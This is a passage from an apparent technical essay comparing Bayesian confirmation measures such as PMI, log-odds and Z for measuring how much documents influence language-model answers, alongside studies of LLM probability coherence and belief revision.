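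To illustrate modularity, suppose a patient takes two tests like the one above, with independent errors. The first positive result raises the probability of the disease from 0.001 to 0.018, and the second raises it to 0.245. L is 2.89 both times. D rises from 0.017 to 0.227 and R falls from 2.87 to 2.63, even though the two tests are equally reliable.

### Arguments that depend on the measure

These differences matter because many of philosophers' conclusions depend on the choice of measure. In *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation* (1999), Fitelson examined seven well-known arguments and found that each is valid under some measures and invalid under others. He called this the *problem of measure sensitivity*.

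One of these arguments concerns irrelevant conjunctions. If evidence confirms a hypothesis, it also confirms the hypothesis joined to an unrelated claim. In Clark Glymour's example, the Stark effect, an observation about light from atoms in an electric field, would confirm the conjunction of quantum mechanics and the claim that the president of the Mormon church is infallible. John Earman replied that this does little harm as long as the evidence confirms the conjunction less than quantum mechanics alone. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004) proposed a similar reply for evidence that the hypothesis makes more probable but doesn't guarantee.

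The reply works for D, L and Z, but not for R. Take the small-town library in case A, where the passage raises the probability of 1931 from 0.02 to 0.95. Now add the claim that the first librarian kept a cat. Suppose this has a probability of 0.5 and has nothing to do with the date or the passage. The probability of the combined claim goes from 0.01 to 0.475:

| Hypothesis | D | R | L | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
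| The library opened in 1931 | 0.93 | 3.86 | 6.84 | 0.95 |
| It opened in 1931 and its first librarian kept a cat | 0.47 | 3.86 | 4.50 | 0.47 |

R stays the same because the added claim halves both probabilities in the ratio. For the same reason, a long sentence in which only one detail comes from the documents can have the same PMI as that detail alone, so a high PMI doesn't show that the evidence supports everything in the answer.

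Fitelson's results left open the possibility that one measure might be right for every purpose, since the measure D makes all the arguments he considered valid. Brössel ruled this out in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux*. He took two of the old arguments, on irrelevant conjunctions and on whether black ravens confirm that all ravens are black, and added two newer ones about inductive logic and the assessment of theories. No measure makes all four valid, so a philosopher who wants to keep one measure for every purpose must give up at least one argument that many colleagues accept.

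### PMI and the objections to R

If we take the model's answer as the hypothesis and the question as background, R becomes log[P(a|q,e)/P(a|q)], which is the formula for PMI. PMI, the score researchers use most often on language models, is therefore the measure that confirmation theorists reject most often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports some consensus that there are compelling objections to R, and leaves R out of its later results.

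Eells and Fitelson (2002), in *Symmetries and Asymmetries in Evidential Support*, put several of these objections in terms of a randomly drawn card. The scores for their example are:

| Evidence | Hypothesis | D | R | L | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is the seven of spades | It is black | 0.50 | 0.69 | ∞ | 1 |
| It is black | It is the seven of spades | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| It isn't the seven of spades | It is black | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
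| It is the seven of spades | It is red | −0.50 | −∞ | −∞ | −1 |

Learning that a card is the seven of spades proves that it is black, but learning that it is black leaves 26 cards it could be. The first piece of evidence should therefore confirm its hypothesis much more strongly than the second, but R gives both the same score. Swapping evidence and hypothesis never changes R, which is why PMI is called "mutual".

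Eells and Fitelson also think that evidence should confirm a hypothesis exactly as much as it disconfirms the hypothesis's negation. They argue that total credibility is fixed, so whatever a hypothesis gains, its negation must lose. R fails this test too, giving 0.69 for black and minus infinity for red. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, but the first objection is enough for them to reject R. Learning that the card is the seven of spades should also tell us far more about its colour than learning that it isn't, and all four measures give this result. Of the five measures Eells and Fitelson tested, only D and L met all their requirements. Z, which came later, also meets them.

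The first objection matters less for tests of language models than for a theory of support. An experimenter already knows which text is the evidence and which is the answer, so a formula that gives the same score when the two are swapped does no obvious harm. The second objection is more serious. In case B, the PMI of the answer 1969 is 0.085 nats, while the PMI of "any other answer" is log(0.02/0.10), or −1.61 nats. Both numbers describe the same change in the same model, so whether the passage's effect looks negligible or large depends on which one is reported.

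PMI's upper limit creates a similar problem for R. The seven of spades proves that the card is black but scores only 0.69, while evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from 0.02 to 0.05 scores 0.92.

Milne (1996) defends R in *log[P(h/eb)/P(h/b)] Is the One True Measure of Confirmation*. He listed five conditions that any measure should plausibly meet and proved that only R meets them all. L meets the first four but fails the fifth, which requires evidence to confirm two hypotheses equally whenever they make the evidence equally probable. This condition is a weaker form of the law of likelihood, and it forces "it is a spade" and "it is the seven of spades" to have the same score.

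Huber (2008), in *Milne's Argument for the Log-Ratio Measure*, showed that Milne's result depends on which probabilities his conditions compare. The log-ratio measure, R, compares the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true with its overall probability. Huber rewrote Milne's conditions to use the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false in place of its overall probability, and the same proof then picked out L as the one true measure. He suggests reading both proofs as descriptions of what each measure compares, which leaves open which comparison we should care about. Milne himself may have changed his mind, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts his 1996 paper with his work from 2010 when it lists the objections to R.

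### The cases for L and for Z

The best reason to prefer L is that it separates the strength of the evidence from the opinion a person starts with. Suppose two doctors see the same positive test. Before the test, one thought the patient had a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the disease, and the other thought the chance was 1 in 2. The second doctor's probability rises to 0.95, so D is 0.45. For the first doctor, D is 0.017. L is 2.89 for both, because they agree on how often the test is positive for people with and without the disease.

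Vassend (2014) gives a different argument for L in *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity*. We often want to compare differences between scores, for example to decide that one hypothesis is much better confirmed than another. But probabilities are never exact. A person who puts the chance of rain at 75% would be no less reasonable to put it at 74% or 76%. Vassend therefore requires small variations in the probabilities to have the same effect on the score wherever they occur. His proof goes roughly as follows:

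1. Write the score as f(x,y), where x is the probability before the evidence and y is the probability after it.
2. Let a small variation in x be x(1 − x)ε, where ε is a small number. With ε = 0.1, this is 0.025 when x is 0.5, but only 0.001 when x is 0.01 or 0.99. A change of 0.025 would be trivial in the first case and enormous in the others.
3. Require this variation to change the score by the same amount for every x and y. As ε shrinks, the rate at which f changes with x must then be a constant divided by x(1 − x).
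4. Adding up those changes gives a constant times log[x/(1 − x)], which is the log-odds of x. The same reasoning applies to y.
5. The score must be zero when x and y are equal, so the two constants must cancel. This leaves the log-odds of y minus the log-odds of x, multiplied by a positive constant, which is L.

Vassend concludes only that L is the right measure if differences between confirmation scores mean anything, and they may not. The argument also depends on the second step. Near certainty, L can change a great deal when the probability barely changes. If the evidence-given probability in case B were 0.998 instead of 0.98, L would rise from 1.69 to 4.02. Someone who doubts that a model's probabilities are accurate to two decimal places should be wary of treating that as a large difference. L is also infinite for conclusive evidence, so a single conclusive item makes an average over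 many questions useless.

Crupi and colleagues defend Z as an extension of ordinary deductive logic. They start from the principle that conclusive evidence should always score higher than inconclusive evidence. D and R both violate it. D, for example, is only 0.10 when evidence proves a hypothesis that already had a probability of 0.90. To fix this, they divide a measure by the value it would have if the evidence were conclusive. For D, that value is 1 − P(h), and the result is Z. A version of R without the logarithm, P(h|e)/P(h) − 1, has a maximum of [1 − P(h)]/P(h), and dividing by that also gives Z. Crupi and colleagues did this for seven measures, and every one became Z.

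L already satisfies that principle, so they needed a second one to choose between L and Z. The second principle requires a measure to have the same symmetries as deductive logic. Drawing a jack proves that the card is a face card, but drawing a face card doesn't prove that it is a jack, so confirmation should depend on the direction. Disconfirmation should be the same in both directions, even when it isn't conclusive, because drawing an ace rules out a face card just as completely as drawing a face card rules out an ace. Z meets both requirements, but L depends on the direction for disconfirmation too.

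They also compared the measures with people's judgements from an earlier experiment. The 26 participants knew that an urn was either A, with 30 black and 10 white balls, or B, with 15 black and 25 white. They watched ten balls being drawn without replacement and judged how much each draw affected the two hypotheses. The table gives the average correlation between these judgements and each measure's scores.

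| Measure | Hypothesis: urn A | Hypothesis: urn B |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.756 | 0.775 |
| L | 0.740 | 0.754 |
| R | 0.619 | 0.557 |
| D | 0.573 | 0.589 |
| Final probability only | 0.488 | 0.508 |

Z's lead over L was small, and for urn A it could have been due to chance. The gap between those two and the other measures was larger. The low figures for final probability suggest that people with no training in the subject distinguish relevance from firmness. These results don't prove that Z or L is correct, since people can judge evidence badly, but a match with careful intuition is some reason to favour a measure.

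Z has critics too, including Fitelson, who published *A Problem for Confirmation Measure Z* in 2021. Brössel points out that Z handles irrelevant conjunctions well only when the evidence is favourable. Suppose the evidence lowers a hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.10. Adding an unrelated claim with a probability of 0.5 changes these figures to 0.25 and 0.05. Z is −0.80 both times, whereas D shrinks from −0.40 to −0.20 and L from −2.20 to −1.85. Z is therefore as insensitive to irrelevant additions as R, but only for disconfirmation. A defender of Z could accept this, because evidence that refutes a claim refutes any longer claim containing it just as completely, so it isn't obvious that the addition should weaken the disconfirmation.

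### One right measure, or several?

Hájek and Joyce describe three ways to respond to this disagreement. One is to keep looking for conditions that single out the right measure. Another is to rely only on conclusions that hold under every reasonable measure. The third, which Joyce favours, is pluralism, the view that the measures quantify different things and don't compete. On this view, R compares a hypothesis's probabilities before and after the evidence, which Joyce treats as the total evidence for it, while L compares its odds, which show the balance between the evidence for the hypothesis and the evidence against it.

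Pluralism seems the most useful attitude for testing language models, because the experimenter usually has a particular question in mind. The measures give these results for the three cases:

| Case | D | R (PMI) | L | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unknown fact | 0.93 | 3.86 | 6.84 | 0.95 |
| B: known fact, model follows the text | 0.08 | 0.085 | 1.69 | 0.80 |
| C: known fact, model ignores the text | 0.08 | 0.085 | 1.69 | 0.80 |

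Whether the passage mattered much in cases B and C depends on the measure. R is 45 times higher in case A than in the other two, L is four times higher, and Z is only about 1.2 times higher. D measures how much more often the model gives its answer because of the passage, and it is small for the known fact. Z measures how much of the model's remaining doubt the passage removed, which was most of it. When a researcher reports that a model "barely used" its documents on familiar questions, the result may be due to the use of PMI as the measure.

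None of these measures can separate case B from case C, though, because the two cases have the same evidence-free and evidence-given probabilities. Any measure that separates them needs a third number, such as the edited-evidence probability.

Vassend argues that a measure of confirmation should use only those two probabilities. If it also depended on how probable the evidence was, we could change the score by adding an irrelevant fact to the evidence. This is a good argument about support, because padding a document with trivia shouldn't change how well it supports a claim. But the restriction also excludes S, which also uses the hypothesis's probability if the evidence is false. That makes S closer to a measure of what would happen if the passage were different.

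### Whose probabilities?

The formulas do not specify whose probabilities to use. Brössel treats this as a separate task from choosing a measure, and philosophers disagree about it just as much. Carnap hoped that logic alone could fix the probability of any hypothesis given any evidence. His later formulas contain an adjustable number, λ, that sets how cautiously to learn from experience, and Hájek and Joyce object that logic does not determine its value. Many philosophers instead use a person's own degrees of confidence. Critics object that personal opinions and biases have no place in science. Defenders answer that the opinions of competent scientists are usually a good guide to the truth and that, under certain conditions, differences in starting opinion fade as evidence accumulates.

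When a language model is given documents, whether a score measures support or influence depends on whose probabilities it uses. The probabilities of a reasonable judge, who understands the documents and has sensible background beliefs, show how strongly the evidence supports the answer. The model's own probabilities show how much the evidence influenced the model. Support and influence can differ, as in these two invented examples. In the first, the question is when a library opened, and the passage gives the year, but the model doesn't use it. In the second, the question is when the Eiffel Tower opened, and the passage gives only the opening year of a nearby hotel. The model copies that year, so the passage influences the answer without supporting it.

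| Example | Judge's probability of the answer | L for the judge | Model's probability of the answer | L for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant passage, unused | 0.02 → 0.95 | 6.84 | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0 |
| Irrelevant passage, copied | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 → 0.80 | 3.58 |

The judge must also not already know the answer. Someone who is sure that the Moon landing happened in 1969 can hardly become more confident by reading a passage that gives that date, even though the passage plainly supports the answer. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

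The small model used in PMI-FAITH was a judge in this sense, because it scored chatbot replies it had not written. The formulas work only if the probabilities behave like degrees of confidence, whether they come from a judge or from the model being tested, but a language model assigns probabilities to strings of words.

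## Do language models' probabilities fit the assumptions of confirmation theory?

Every confirmation measure takes its inputs from a single probability function, which assigns a probability to each statement and each combination of statements. These probabilities constrain one another; for example, P(h), P(e|h) and P(e|¬h) determine P(h|e) through Bayes' theorem. Probabilities that obey such constraints are *coherent*. A language model produces a separate set of probabilities for each prompt. Each set adds up to 1, but nothing in the model's design makes the probabilities from different prompts coherent with one another.

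Suppose a library opened in either 1931 or 1947, and the evidence is the sentence "The Depression delayed the building work." An experimenter could use four prompts, with these invented results:

| Prompt | Text the experimenter scores | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1931 | 0.20 |
| The question and the sentence | 1931 | 0.50 |
| A statement that the library opened in 1931 | the sentence | 0.00060 |
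| A statement that the library opened in 1947 | the sentence | 0.00002 |

There are two ways to calculate L from these numbers. The change in the log-odds of 1931 is log(0.50/0.50) − log(0.20/0.80), or 1.39 nats. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is log(0.00060/0.00002), or 3.40 nats. The two would be equal if the model's probabilities were coherent, but the second is more than twice the first. The likelihoods imply that the sentence should have raised the probability of 1931 to 0.88, but the model gave it only 0.50.

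### Testing for coherence

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) treat coherence as a precondition for reading a model's output as degrees of confidence. They test for coherence with *Dutch books*, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. For example, suppose a bettor gives a probability of 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative, and buys a bet on each at those prices. If the winning bet pays 1, the bettor spends 1.10 and gets back 1. Any set of probabilities that breaks the basic laws of probability allows a set of bets like this.

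Filbry and colleagues found that models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning, and did far better when they could reason and run code. But solving a probability problem with all the numbers supplied is easier than assigning consistent probabilities based on ordinary text.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, compared the two kinds of task using the law of total probability:

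P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X|z)

In one set of questions, X is a claim and z is whether the source reporting it is careful or careless, which the model must infer from the source's record. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that the source is careful, and gives the claim a probability of 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. Its overall probability for the claim should then be 0.78. If it gives 0.70 when asked directly, the gap is 0.42 in log-odds.

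Potash asked seven recent models for each of these numbers separately. The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. On invented problems that stated every probability, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. On chains of linked claims with only verbal descriptions such as "usually", the average gap reached 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Most documents that people give to models are more like the chains with verbal descriptions.

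Some of the incoherence is random. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26. Once Potash removed the variation between wordings of a question, a typical gap of 0.28 remained for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM, and GLM's could have been due to chance. Averaging several answers would therefore help more with GLM than with Gemini.

The prompt also affects coherence. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), forecasts of an asset's next-day return were significantly more coherent when the prompt's introduction mentioned the next three days instead of the next two. An experimenter can't assume that a model that is coherent with one prompt will be coherent with another.

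### Comparing the two routes to L

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured how far the two routes to L agree in real models. For two rival hypotheses h₁ and h₂ and evidence e, they calculated:

expected update = log [P(e|h₁) / P(e|h₂)]

observed update = log [P(h₁|e) / P(h₂|e)] − log [P(h₁) / P(h₂)]

The *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* (BCC) is the correlation between the two across many cases. All the probabilities come from tokens, and every prompt contains some earlier conversation. In one case, the evidence is the phrase "social observers", which follows "I prefer reading", and the hypotheses are "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen", which follow "My favourite author is".

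They tested models trained only to predict text, with up to 15 billion parameters, on 6,460 such comparisons. The table includes the gradient (how much the observed update rises per unit of expected update) and how often the two updates went in the same direction. If the probabilities were coherent, the BCC and the gradient would both be 1.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Gradient | Same direction |
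|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |
| Pythia | 12.0 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 10.3 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

Larger models were generally more coherent, but even for the best of them, the two routes differed in about a quarter of cases on which hypothesis the evidence favoured.

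Imran and colleagues chose a correlation because a useless model could score perfectly on a measure of error. A model that gave every token the same probability would have zero error, because both updates would always be zero. But a correlation doesn't show whether the updates are the right size. If every observed update were a third of the expected one, the BCC would still be 1, so the gradient matters as well.

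The low gradients are partly due to scatter, because the gradient of an ordinary regression line equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. This implies that the Llama model's observed updates were about 62% as spread out as the expected ones, a smaller shortfall than the gradient of 0.46 suggests.

The gradient was also lower when the model assigned the evidence a lower probability. A retrieved passage of several hundred words is far less probable than a phrase like "social observers", so the two routes would probably agree even less for real documents.

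### Stated, token-level and sampled confidence

Token probabilities are one way to measure a model's confidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) compares them with two others. *Stated confidence* is the number a model gives, along with its answer, for how likely that answer is to be right. *Sampled confidence* is how often the most common answer appears when the experimenter asks the same question repeatedly.

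Kim and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on science questions, trivia and school mathematics. The table gives the average confidence over the six combinations of model and dataset:

| Evidence | Stated | Token | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| True passage | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Passage for another question | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Conflicting: each sentence replaced by a false one | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
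| Contradictory: true passage plus false versions of half its sentences | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Right answer reached by bad reasoning | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

True evidence raised confidence in all six combinations, regardless of the method. Contradictory evidence raised it almost as much. Irrelevant passages lowered average confidence, though they should have had no effect. The drop was smaller when the passage came from a completely different field.

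The results for conflicting evidence are harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models don't consistently treat such evidence as disconfirming. However, they measured confidence in whichever answer the model gave, which could change when the evidence was added. With conflicting evidence, GPT-3.5's stated confidence on the mathematics questions was 0.93, although only 2% of its answers were correct. If a model switches answers and is as confident in the new one as it was in the old one, the evidence has strongly disconfirmed the old answer without changing the average confidence. A confirmation measure needs the probability of the same answer with and without the evidence.

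The choice of method also interacts with the choice of measure. As an illustration, we can treat the averages with no evidence and with the true passage as P(h) and P(h|e):

| Method | D | R | L | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.39 | 0.72 |
| Token | 0.27 | 0.38 | 1.45 | 0.66 |
| Sampled | 0.22 | 0.26 | 2.07 | 0.84 |

The evidence appears to affect token probabilities most when the effect is measured by D and R, and least when it is measured by Z.

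Kim and colleagues also varied the strength of the evidence for the science questions. They compared respected sources with anonymous posts, detailed passages with vague ones, recent findings with old ones, and experiments with eyewitness reports. Stronger evidence significantly raised stated confidence (p = 0.015) and sampled confidence (p = 0.038), but not token probability (p = 0.758). These tests compared a handful of averages instead of individual questions, so the last result only weakly suggests that token probability doesn't depend on the strength of the evidence. It is still a reason for caution about using token probability to judge how good a source is.

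### Belief revision in decibans

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) studies how models revise the probability they state for a hypothesis as evidence accumulates. A typical hypothesis is that a drug makes a gene less active in a certain line of cancer cells. The model sees up to 16 related experimental results, added one at a time, and gives a new probability after each.

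The size of each revision is L, the change in log-odds, measured in *decibans*. A deciban is a tenth of a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale:

L in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(new odds / old odds)

Evidence worth 10 decibans multiplies the odds by 10, and evidence worth 1 deciban multiplies them by about 1.26. One nat is about 4.34 decibans. The positive test for a rare disease multiplied the odds by 18, so it was worth 12.6 decibans.

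Igoe and colleagues then checked whether the revisions were the right size. If a model raises the odds of some hypotheses tenfold, those hypotheses should turn out to be true at ten times the odds of hypotheses that started at similar probabilities but were barely revised. They summarise this with a slope, β, which is 1 if revisions are the right size on average and below 1 if they are too large. For Qwen3-30B, answering without reasoning, β was 0.13, so a tenfold revision (10 decibans) corresponded to a real change in the odds of only a factor of 1.35 (1.3 decibans). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did better, but also overreacted. After training on this task, one version of Qwen3 reached a β of 0.89.

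This estimate may exaggerate the overreaction. Each stated probability came from a single reply, and random variation between replies biases β towards zero. Igoe and colleagues also excluded cases in which the stated probability didn't change, which made up 68% of the revisions by the best-calibrated model. That model's β of 0.89 therefore describes only about a third of its responses to new evidence.

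These models revised too much and those tested by Imran and colleagues revised too little, but the two studies used different standards, and a model can meet one without meeting the other. Imran and colleagues compared each model's revisions with its own likelihoods, while Igoe and colleagues compared revisions with which hypotheses were true.

Two further tests used combinations of evidence. One presented the same results in different orders, which shouldn't affect the final probability. The version of Qwen3 with the most accurate forecasts gave earlier evidence about 1 deciban too much weight. The other test compared the combined effect of a supporting and a refuting result with the sum of their separate effects. For the untrained Qwen3, the difference was 7.5 decibans, or a factor of 5.7 in the odds. This isn't necessarily incoherent, because L adds up only when the results are independent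 given the truth or falsity of the hypothesis, and related experiments may not be. But adding up L for separate documents can give a very different total from measuring L for all of them at once.

### The same prediction from different amounts of evidence

Even coherent probabilities don't show how much evidence an answer is based on. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, distinguish the *content* of a belief, which is what the model currently predicts, from its *weight*, which is the amount of evidence that prediction is worth. This weight differs from Good's weight of evidence, L, which measures a change in probability.

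Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely at first. After k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is:

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give a probability of 0.5, but new tosses change the two predictions by different amounts:

| Tosses so far | Prediction now | After 1 more head | After 16 more tosses with 4 heads |
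|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 20 heads in 40 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.43 |

We can't tell these two cases apart by measuring the current probability or by comparing it with the starting probability. The prediction was also 0.5 before any tosses, so D, R, L and Z are all zero for the hypothesis that the next toss will be heads, even though we have learned a great deal about the coin from 40 tosses.

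Li and colleagues therefore measured weight by adding new tosses. If the old evidence had a proportion π of heads, and m new tosses have a proportion κ, they fit:

new prediction = c + aπ + Sκ

weight = m × a/S

Here a is the influence of the old evidence and S is the influence of the new evidence. The ideal reasoner with 40 old tosses and 16 new ones has a = 40/58 and S = 16/58, so the weight is 16 × 40/16 = 40 tosses.

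They gave nine open-weight models 64 tosses, either as a full list or as a summary of the number of heads and tails. An ideal reasoner would treat these as the same evidence, with a weight of 64. They also asked for the prediction in two ways, as the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses and as the probability of heads on the next toss. Three of the models show how much the results varied:

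| Model | List, next 100 | Summary, next 100 | List, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

All nine models gave the same 64 tosses a weight equivalent to between 20 and 53 tosses when they were shown as a list, and between 9 and 151 when they were summarized. Larger models were no closer to 64. But when three of the models reasoned first, they wrote down the counts and added the new tosses, and the weight was between 58 and 67 in both formats. Li and colleagues suggest that the models don't store a count of the evidence and instead work out its weight from the text each time.

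The content of a belief also depended on how they measured it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of heads as the next token closely followed the proportion of heads in a list of 64 tosses, with a slope of 0.74. The model's estimate for the next 100 tosses hardly followed that proportion, with a slope of 0.02. When a source stated the coin's bias, the estimate followed the statement but the next-token probability did not. Both readings came from token probabilities, so asking a different question was enough to change the result, even with the same kind of measurement.

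The same problem could arise with retrieved documents, which Li and colleagues didn't test. Two models might both give an answer a probability of 0.95 after reading a passage, but only one might keep that answer when another document contradicts it.

### Which measures can an experimenter use?

To measure how evidence affects a model's output, an experimenter can calculate D, R, L and Z from token probabilities. These measures compare the probability of one answer under two conditions, and the comparison is meaningful even if the two probabilities don't come from a single coherent probability function.

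Results that use Bayes' theorem to connect different prompts are much less secure. An experimenter shouldn't replace the change in log-odds with a likelihood ratio calculated from P(e|h), because the two can differ greatly. PMI should be the same whether the experimenter scores the answer given the evidence or the evidence given the answer, but the two scores may differ in practice. The susceptibility score calls for the same caution because it assumes the law of total probability.

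Stated probabilities are more suitable when a strong model judges how well the evidence supports an answer. They refer to the claim instead of a string of words, and recent models can give fairly coherent ones. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) inferred a model's underlying belief from many different responses. For the best models, one stated probability achieved over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance, but for weak models it summarized that belief much less well.

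The size of a score computed from a model's stated probabilities is hard to interpret, because models round their answers and often overreact to evidence. Rounding matters most for L, because small changes in probabilities near 0 or 1 can change it a lot. Rankings of evidence are therefore easier to defend than exact values of L.

| Method | Best use | Measures available | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
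| Token probability | Effect on the model's output | D, R, L and Z | Likelihoods may give a different L |
| Sampling | Effect on output when token probabilities are unavailable | D, and often the others | L is infinite if the answer goes from some replies to all of them |
| Stated probability | A strong model's judgement of support | D, R, L and Z | Rounding and overreaction distort the size of L |

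The three methods usually all show that a true, relevant passage raises confidence, but they can give different results for how much it does and whether a better source makes a difference. Scores from different methods therefore shouldn't be put on the same scale. None of the methods can measure the weight of a belief, meaning how firmly the model holds an answer, from a single reading. To measure that, an experimenter has to add contrary evidence and ask again.

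## What happens to the measures when the model already knows the answer?

A score that compares an answer's probability with and without the evidence is limited by how far that probability can rise. If a model already gives the answer a probability of 0.90 from memory, even a perfect passage can add only 0.10. In the Moon-landing cases, the model in case B follows the passage and the model in case C ignores it, but the probability rises from 0.90 to 0.98 in both.

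This *ceiling* affects the four confirmation measures differently. The table gives their scores for a passage that raises the answer's probability to 0.995 from each of four starting points.

| Evidence-free probability | D | R (PMI) | L | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.975 | 3.91 | 9.19 | 0.995 |
| 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.69 | 5.29 | 0.990 |
| 0.90 | 0.095 | 0.10 | 3.10 | 0.950 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.70 | 0.500 |

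D and R shrink towards zero as the starting probability approaches 1. L has no upper limit, and Z can always reach 1, no matter how little doubt there was to remove.

L and Z have a different weakness. On very familiar questions, where the evidence-free probability is close to 1, they can make random variation look like support from the evidence. If that probability is 0.99, a rise of half a percentage point gives a Z of 0.50, but a fall of the same size gives only −0.005. If the probability rose by that much on half the questions in a test and fell by that much on the other half, for reasons unrelated to the evidence, the average D would be zero, but the average Z would be about 0.25 and the average L about 0.14 nats.

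Switching from PMI to L or Z therefore gets rid of the low scores, but it still doesn't separate case B from case C.

### The problem of old evidence

The philosophers' problem of old evidence involves a similar difficulty. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, pointed out that scientists often support new theories with facts they have known for years. In 1915, Einstein argued for his theory of gravitation by showing that it explained a slow shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had established more than half a century earlier. Other physicists found this very persuasive. But if evidence e is already certain, then P(e) and P(e|T) are both 1, and Bayes' theorem gives the theory T the same probability as before:

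P(T|e) = P(T) × P(e|T)/P(e) = P(T)

Evidence that is already almost certain can barely raise a theory's probability, so it hardly helps to reply that nobody is ever completely certain. If a theory with a probability of 0.30 entails the evidence e, and P(e) is 0.99, learning e raises the theory's probability only to 0.303.

In this problem the evidence is already probable, whereas in case B the answer is. Christensen (1999), in *Measuring Confirmation*, calls the difficulty in case B the *Probable Hypotheses problem* and notes that it is very similar to the first problem but much less well known. R treats the two problems identically because its value stays the same when evidence and hypothesis are swapped. It can't exceed the smaller of −log P(h) and −log P(e). Both problems arise at once when a passage only states a date that the reader already knows.

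Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, divides Glymour's problem according to what came first:

- **Old new evidence.** Someone proposes a theory and then discovers evidence that makes it more probable. Later, the evidence is familiar and can't raise the probability again, but it still seems to be good evidence.
- **New old evidence.** Someone already knows the evidence and then proposes a theory that explains it. The puzzle is how the evidence can confirm the theory at that moment.
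- **Old old evidence.** Someone knew the evidence before the theory existed, and the theory has now been around for some time. The evidence still seems to support it.

The last two each have a version in which the scientist designed the theory to explain the evidence. Eells thinks the evidence itself gives such a theory no support.

A model that reads a passage about the Moon landing is most like a person with what Eells calls "old new evidence", because training on the same fact has already affected the model. Eells accepts that being told a fact again doesn't confirm anything, but on his account the fact is still part of the evidence for a theory because it once made the theory more probable.

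Christensen objects with the example of a man who wonders whether deer live in a wood. He finds droppings, which make him almost sure, and then a shed antler, which can add very little to his confidence. The antler is just as good a sign of deer, but the historical account gives more weight to whichever he found first. Applied to language models, the account would nearly always give more weight to the training data, because training comes before the prompt.

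### Imagining that the evidence is unknown

Another response is to ask what someone would believe if they didn't know the evidence. Colin Howson proposed this in 1984, as Sprenger's *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2014) describes. We remove the old evidence from what the person knows, then ask how much their confidence in the theory would change if they learned it.

This works well for coin tosses, because we know how probable two heads and a tail were before anyone tossed the coin. Glymour doubted that it would work for Mercury. Urbain Le Verrier calculated the shift in the mid-nineteenth century, Simon Newcomb got a substantially higher figure around 1890, and Eric Doolittle got nearly the same figure as Newcomb by a different method in 1912. Confidence grew over decades, so there is no single earlier moment to go back to. Eells adds that knowing the evidence may once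 have saved the person's life, in which case they would have died without it and would now have no beliefs. Also, if we remove one fact but keep others that imply it, the person could work it out again.

Sprenger keeps the counterfactual idea but doesn't tie it to anyone's actual past. The probabilities belong to an imagined scientist who understands how theories bear on observations but doesn't know the whole observational record. This scientist can ask how probable Mercury's shift would be if Einstein's theory were true, and how probable if it were false.

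Sprenger then proves that, under fairly weak conditions, discovering that a theory entails a known fact makes the theory more probable. Suppose a theory has a probability of 0.30 and an even chance of entailing the fact, whether or not the theory is true. If the theory is true, the fact has a probability of 1 when the theory entails it and 0.40 when it doesn't. If the theory is false, the fact has a probability of 0.20. The fact alone raises the theory's probability to 0.60, and discovering that the theory entails the fact raises it further to 0.68.

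A language model might similarly know that a town hall opened in 1929 and that the library opened two years later, but not answer 1931 when asked what year the library opened. A passage that put the two facts side by side would contain nothing new, but it could make 1931 much more probable. The ceiling therefore depends on whether the model can already produce the answer, not on whether it knows the facts in the passage.

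### How far the comparison holds

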